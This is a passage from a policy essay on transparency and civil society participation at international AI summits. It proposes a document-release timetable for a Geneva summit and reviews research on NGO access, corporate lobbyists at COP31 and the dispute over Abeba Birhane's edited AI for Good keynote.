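| Two weeks before | 7 June | Final agenda, marking each closed session and the reason | Details of security briefings |
| Closing day | 22 June | Declaration, signatories and the full text of all pledges | Nothing |
| Nine weeks after | 24 August | Unattributed minutes of the drafting sessions; final list of attendees | Speakers' names; security information |
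| Six months after | 22 December 2027 | Costs, sponsors and exhibitors' payments | Bank details and similar data |
| One year after | 22 June 2028 | Remaining drafts; governments' written proposals, with names; a list of papers still withheld | Papers that could still cause specific harm, each with a reason and a release date |

The first draft should be the host's own. No government will have conceded anything yet, so publishing it reveals no concessions. By the second draft, some governments will have conceded points, so the host may leave out who asked for each change. Governments can then negotiate in private for the last six weeks. Outsiders will not see every late amendment, but they will know what the text looked like before those negotiations began.

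If a government objects to releasing a joint draft, the rules published in December should require it to give a specific reason, and the host should decide whether that reason is good enough. Without such a rule, the most secretive participant would determine what gets released, as it could in the ACTA talks.

The December date is the most urgent because it is about two weeks away. Switzerland could meet it by publishing a few pages on its website, since a timetable and criteria don't require anyone else's agreement. If it needs longer, it could publish them in January and keep the later dates. The date for the first draft is less flexible, because a month's delay would leave the drafters only three weeks to collect comments and write replies before the second draft is due.

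## What openness has been shown to change, and what it costs

Campaigners who want rules like these for AI summits usually argue that openness improves agreements and increases public trust. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly at the UN and in the climate talks. None of the studies below covers the AI summits, so applying their results to Geneva means assuming that governments treat AI much as they treat other subjects.

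### How international organisations opened up

Outside groups have far more access to international organisations than they did before 1990. In *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014) measured access to 50 organisations from 1950 to 2010. They sorted a list of 182 organisations by subject and region, then drew the 50 at random, so the sample includes the International Coffee Organization as well as the UN. They scored 298 bodies within these organisations separately, because a council and a committee of the same organisation can have different access rules.

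They gave each way into a body four scores.

| Score | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: what outsiders can do | 1 for watching a meeting | 4 for voting or bringing a legal complaint |
| Range: who qualifies | 1 for a few named or very select groups | 4 for anyone interested |
| Permanence | 0.5 for ad hoc access | 1 for a lasting right |
| Legal basis | 0.5 for an official's decision | 1.5 for a treaty |

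The formula is (depth + range) × permanence × legal basis, and a body with several arrangements gets the average of their scores. The right of NGOs with consultative status to speak at ECOSOC scores (3 + 2) × 1 × 1 = 5. A summit host who invites a few named groups to speak at one meeting would score (3 + 1) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The invited groups might say as much as they would at ECOSOC, but the next host can leave them out.

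About three quarters of the growth in access came from existing bodies that changed their rules, and the rest from new bodies. By 2010, 208 bodies were open to some extent, and 71 of those offered some access to anyone interested. Another 86 were completely closed, including the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund.

In 2010, human rights bodies were the most open, and finance and security bodies were the least open. Access also depended on a body's task, with bodies that check whether states keep their promises the most open and those that make decisions consistently the least. Drafting a declaration involves making decisions, and AI often raises security questions, so the closed drafting rooms at AI summits fit an old pattern. Campaigners may find it easier to win a role in monitoring summit promises than in drafting them.

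The researchers attribute most of the variation in openness to how much an organisation needs outsiders' expertise and services, how democratic its members are, and how strongly governments want to keep control. They found only limited support for the common view that organisations opened because a belief in participation had spread among them. Earlier studies had concentrated on a few famous organisations, such as the UN and the EU, where that belief probably has the most influence.

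These scores cover written rules only. They don't show who attended, what informal access people had or whether small groups could afford the trip. The sample also excludes anything like the AI summits, because an organisation needed at least one permanent body to qualify.

Informal groupings of states are a closer match to the AI summits. For *Informal governance and transnational access in world politics* (2025), Squatrito and Sommerer collected data on 94 of these groupings and found that some admit outsiders and others don't. No single explanation accounted for this difference across the whole sample, so the study gives little basis for predicting how the AI summits will develop.

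### Information in exchange for access

Officials at international organisations often lack specialist knowledge, and they hear about the public's views mainly through governments. Outside groups can supply both kinds of information. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, argue that these groups trade information for access. Officials know that a group will select information that helps its cause, but they can't check everything, so decisions end up reflecting some of what the group wants.

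The researchers tested this with a survey in 2011 and 2012. They approached 900 NGOs involved with the UN, its environment programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States, and 423 completed the questionnaire. Each organisation rated its own influence from 1 to 10. At the UN's central bodies, 45% gave themselves a 6 or higher, compared with 25% at the environment programme and 53% at the three regional organisations.

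The answers about the UN and its environment programme supported the idea of a trade, since groups that supplied more information tended to have more access and report more influence. The answers about the regional organisations only partly supported it. The researchers found mixed or no support for the idea that money, alliances with other groups or public campaigns bring influence.

The surprising result on money applies only to groups that had already got involved or at least shown an interest. About half of the organisations that declined the UN telephone survey said they lacked the resources to take part. The researchers also cite studies of trade, climate and biodiversity talks in which richer groups were over-represented. Money may therefore affect which groups participate more than what happens once they do.

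Self-ratings are a weakness because a group may exaggerate its influence to please its members or play it down to avoid attracting opponents. The researchers checked for both. Groups that depended on membership fees didn't rate themselves higher than others, and business groups didn't rate themselves lower. Interviews with 19 diplomats and UN officials showed no such pattern either. But these checks wouldn't reveal whether all the groups overrate themselves to the same degree. A single survey also can't show whether access brings influence or influential groups get access more easily.

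Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (2016) applies the findings to a group that wants to protect mangroves in Madagascar, advising it to share local information, learn from similar groups abroad and get involved early, when an NGO has the most influence. A trade union preparing for an AI summit could do much the same. It might know how scheduling software affects warehouse workers, which a ministry may never have studied.

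The idea of a trade applies less well to national delegations at the climate talks, where governments sometimes include people from outside groups. Böhmelt (2012), in *A closer look at the information provision rationale*, reasoned that if governments did this to get information, it would be more common among those with weak civil services, democracies, and countries for which climate change was especially pressing. Böhmelt's analysis of delegations from 1995 to 2004 suggests that the information explanation probably doesn't apply to these delegations.

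Both results could be right. UN officials with small staffs may listen to groups that have useful information, while governments choosing their negotiating teams may care more about loyalty or domestic politics. Governments may also copy one another. *Civil society participation in global governance* argues that states with central positions in international networks are more likely to hear about other states' choices and be influenced by them. If so, a few well-connected governments that included a union or rights group in their Geneva delegations might lead others to do the same.

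### Stronger commitments or easier subjects?

*The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations* examines whether environmental groups with access to official talks bring about stronger agreements, as campaigners hope. Statistical research on environmental treaties has found that states tend to make stronger commitments when such groups are more involved, and suggests that the groups help by supplying information that negotiators lack.

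A link like this doesn't prove that the groups caused the difference. *The marginal impact of ENGOs in different types of democratic systems* (Böhmelt, Bernauer and Koubi, 2015) points out that democracies give campaigners more opportunities but also tend to adopt better environmental policies anyway. The same three researchers also found, according to Genovese's (2014) summary, that highly democratic governments may not respond to strong environmental groups.

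The choice of which meetings to open creates a similar problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments reach a strong agreement 80% of the time on easy subjects and 30% of the time on hard ones, whether or not civil society is present. If they open meetings on easy subjects more often than meetings on hard ones, open meetings would end in strong agreements more often than closed ones, even though civil society's presence made no difference.

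| | Easy subjects | Hard subjects | Strong agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 open meetings | 80 meetings, 64 strong agreements | 20 meetings, 6 strong agreements | 70% |
| 100 closed meetings | 20 meetings, 16 strong agreements | 80 meetings, 24 strong agreements | 40% |

Open meetings could seem to do far better even if openness changed nothing, because governments might open only the harmless bodies. The access data give some reason to worry about this, since governments have kept outsiders at a distance in finance, security and decision-making. But governments also open bodies that can embarrass them badly. Monitoring bodies are the most open of all, and anyone can take a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, for example.

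Researchers can partly avoid the problem by comparing the same body before and after it opened. Many bodies changed their rules after 1990, but the end of the Cold War was also changing how governments negotiated.

A lottery for civil society places would give better evidence. If 200 qualified groups applied for 50 places at a summit and the host drew names at random, researchers could check whether the winners' proposals reached the final text more often than the losers'. One summit would be too small to settle much, and some of the winners' proposals might succeed for other reasons, but a host that has to turn groups away anyway could still learn something.

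### What the public thinks of participation

Experiments on public opinion avoid the selection problem because researchers, not governments, decide which descriptions of a negotiation include civil society. The researchers give different descriptions to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their answers.

*More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Climate Policy Journal, 2013) explains why the public could reasonably react either way to outside groups taking part in the climate talks. These groups may bring expert knowledge, but they may also promote narrow interests, and having more participants may make agreement harder.

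*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) found that excluding civil society lowers public support for global climate policy. People favoured involving environmental groups and scientific institutions, but not business. Changing who may take part also had a stronger effect than the existing practice.

Given this last result, a government may lose more support by taking away a seat than by never offering one, which could make a cautious host reluctant to open a meeting in the first place. The result also suggests that the Council of Europe took a bigger risk with public opinion by closing its drafting than an AI summit would, because the Council's observers were used to attending.

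These reactions may be weaker outside an experiment, where most people never learn who attended a negotiation. Climate change is also a more familiar subject than AI governance, and environmental groups are better known than most organisations that work on AI.

The findings don't show whether people care more about the procedure or the result. An experiment on AI could test this by asking people how much they support four versions of an agreement, with strict or loose duties for companies, negotiated with or without civil society. If strict duties raised support by 20 points and civil society participation raised it by 5, the result would matter more. The experiment could also show whether people would accept a weaker agreement in return for a more open process, a choice campaigners rarely put to them.

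### Delay and unequal resources

Critics often warn that open meetings are slow. This is plausible because each extra speaker takes time and each extra drafter may have objections. Neither the access data nor the NGO survey measured how long talks took, so they can't show how much openness slows them.

How much openness delays negotiations probably depends more on what participants may do than on how many attend. More than 92,000 people registered for COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, according to Enternasyonal Dayanışma's *COP31 fosil yakıt şirketleriyle dolu!* (2026). Very few could have slowed the negotiations, because most attendees have no part in drafting. A summit would risk more delay by letting twenty groups propose amendments than by letting two thousand people watch.

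Openness can also benefit those who need it least, such as the large technology companies whose staff answered the open call about the Geneva summit. In the NGO survey, about 70% of the organisations involved with the UN had 30 or fewer permanent staff, so many may have nobody to spare for months of consultations. Asking for two-page submissions instead of twenty-page ones would help them.

### Whom does civil society represent?

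Unlike trade unions, many campaign groups were never elected by the people they want to protect. A research institute may represent nobody, but it doesn't need to if it only offers evidence.

Officials are wrong to dismiss campaigners altogether for lacking an electorate, as they sometimes do. If a group has documented a hundred wrongful arrests, the size of its membership doesn't affect the quality of the evidence. The lack of a mandate matters when the group claims that "the public" supports its demands, and the host should then ask how it knows.

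Dombrowski (2010), in *Filling the gap?*, notes that people often propose NGOs as a remedy for the lack of democracy in international bodies, and examines how environmental and development groups responded to gaps in participation and representation at the climate talks. AI summits have similar gaps. Nearly all the civil society groups at Bletchley were American or British, so they could hardly represent people who label data in Kenya or claim welfare in India. Inviting more groups from London and Washington would have increased attendance without fixing this.

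Governments can also set up or fund organisations that look independent. Such a group may praise its sponsor and take speaking time from real critics, as Ukraine suspected some Russian groups would at the UN's cybersecurity talks. Measures of access such as Tallberg and Sommerer's scores describe only the rules for entry, so a body would keep the same score even if state-backed groups filled every seat.

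A host could ask each organisation about its funding and members, as ECOSOC does, and publish the answers with the guest list. This would help ministers judge whether a speaker is reporting evidence, expressing members' views or repeating a government's line. It would also burden small groups a little, and those in repressive countries might need an exemption.

### Companies at the climate talks

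Rules that let campaigners in can also let businesses in. Tallberg and Sommerer found that international organisations seldom distinguish between non-profit and for-profit groups when they grant access. At the climate talks, companies can attend through their trade associations, among other routes.

In *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026), the campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out compared the provisional list of participants in Antalya with ratings by the research group InfluenceMap. It found 103 companies and industry associations that had lobbied against climate policy or were clearly out of line with it. They included 60 fossil fuel groups, 16 financiers of fossil fuels and 3 big technology groups. The full sector breakdown adds up to 105, so a couple of groups may appear twice.

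The routes that these delegates used are more revealing than the total.

| Route into COP31 | Delegates |
|---|---|
| Extra badges handed out by governments | 222 |
| Badges from non-governmental organisations | 203 |
| Guests of the host country | 45 |
| Official negotiating delegations | 31 |

If nobody appears in two rows, the total is 501 people, and 59% of them came in through a government. Stricter rules for NGOs would therefore have kept out fewer than half. The 31 people on negotiating delegations matter most because they belonged to the teams that negotiate the text. An AI summit with a perfect admission rule for civil society would have the same gap if governments could bring company staff as delegates.

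Campaigners and journalists emphasised another comparison. The headline of Anderson (2026), *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations*, refers to figures such as a six-to-one ratio between these groups and Nepal's delegation. But that ratio compares a single country with 103 organisations, which had an average of about five people each at the summit.

The count also can't show whether business has become more or less prominent. According to Enternasyonal Dayanışma, about one in 25 participants at the previous year's conference in Brazil had ties to fossil fuels. The 501 people in Antalya were about one in 180 participants, but they came from organisations with especially poor lobbying records, so the two figures measure different things. Neither figure shows what the delegates achieved.

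Publishing such counts may have some effect on governments. *EU governments at COP31* (Sabido, 2026) reported that EU governments had brought hundreds of fossil fuel lobbyists to the previous three conferences. Ten days later, *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026) reported that the number had fallen, although France and Belgium were still bringing some. The campaign Sabido writes for opposes such lobbying and has a reason to credit public pressure, and companies may have stayed away for other reasons. But campaigners could make the comparison only because the UN publishes a list of participants, which AI summit hosts don't always do.

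Excluding all companies would also have a drawback, since they know things about AI systems that governments need to learn. Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) argues for giving companies a defined role and for reports that outsiders can check. It draws on a survey of 32 private-sector actors, in which the most common view was that stronger mandatory accountability would benefit both their own organisations and the public. The sample is far too small to represent the industry, and companies that answer such surveys may be more favourable to regulation than those that don't.

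### AI for Good and the dispute over Abeba Birhane's talk

The AI for Good summit in Geneva shows how an open event can give companies a large share of the stage. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs it every year, separately from the government-hosted summits. Attendance grew from about 500 people in 2017 to 11,000 in 2025, according to ITU slides on plans for the 2026 event.

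According to the slides, free entry for "civil society delegations" meant two passes for each NGO accredited to the UN in Geneva, while member states could have an unlimited number. The agency's company members got 25% off, and sponsors could choose between silver, gold and diamond packages.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted the 82 speakers on the main stage in 2025. In Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, 37 (45%) came from industry, 5 from academia, 3 from civil society and 37 from none of these groups. Alanoca and Okolo describe the event as marked by "corporate capture" and say that almost half of its speakers came from technology companies, but Birhane's count covers only the main stage and does not separate technology companies from other industry. Industry's share was also well below the 82% of speaking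 slots that Carolan found went to business in Dublin.

Birhane's own keynote that July gives some evidence of who controls what people say on stage, which a speaker count can't show. About two hours before the keynote, the organisers told her they had flagged it. She could turn it into an interview without slides or remove some of the content. She took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and dropped a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data.

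She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. She told Goudarzi (2025), in an interview for *AI for good, with caveats*, that the organisers had offered to accept the slide if she added hundreds of other logos, so that it didn't single out those companies. They then told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk with that slide. She suspects that another speaker's casual mention of The New York Times had worried them.

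The agency replied that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society. According to Coda Story, it did not deny asking for cuts. Birhane published both versions of her slides, which supports her account of what changed, but she is the only source for how the negotiation went.

Her account doesn't show that any company asked for the changes. A UN agency has its own reasons to avoid offending member states, which could explain the cuts about Gaza and Israel. The request about the logos is harder to explain that way and suggests the organisers wanted to protect particular companies, perhaps including sponsors, from criticism.

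The organisers may also have worried about the legal risk of accusing named companies of crimes, but they had received an abstract more than a month earlier and the slides a week earlier, so they had time to raise such concerns properly. A summit could publish its rules on slides, set a deadline for objections and put each objection in writing. Speakers would then have time to answer or withdraw, and the public could see what the organisers had tried to remove.
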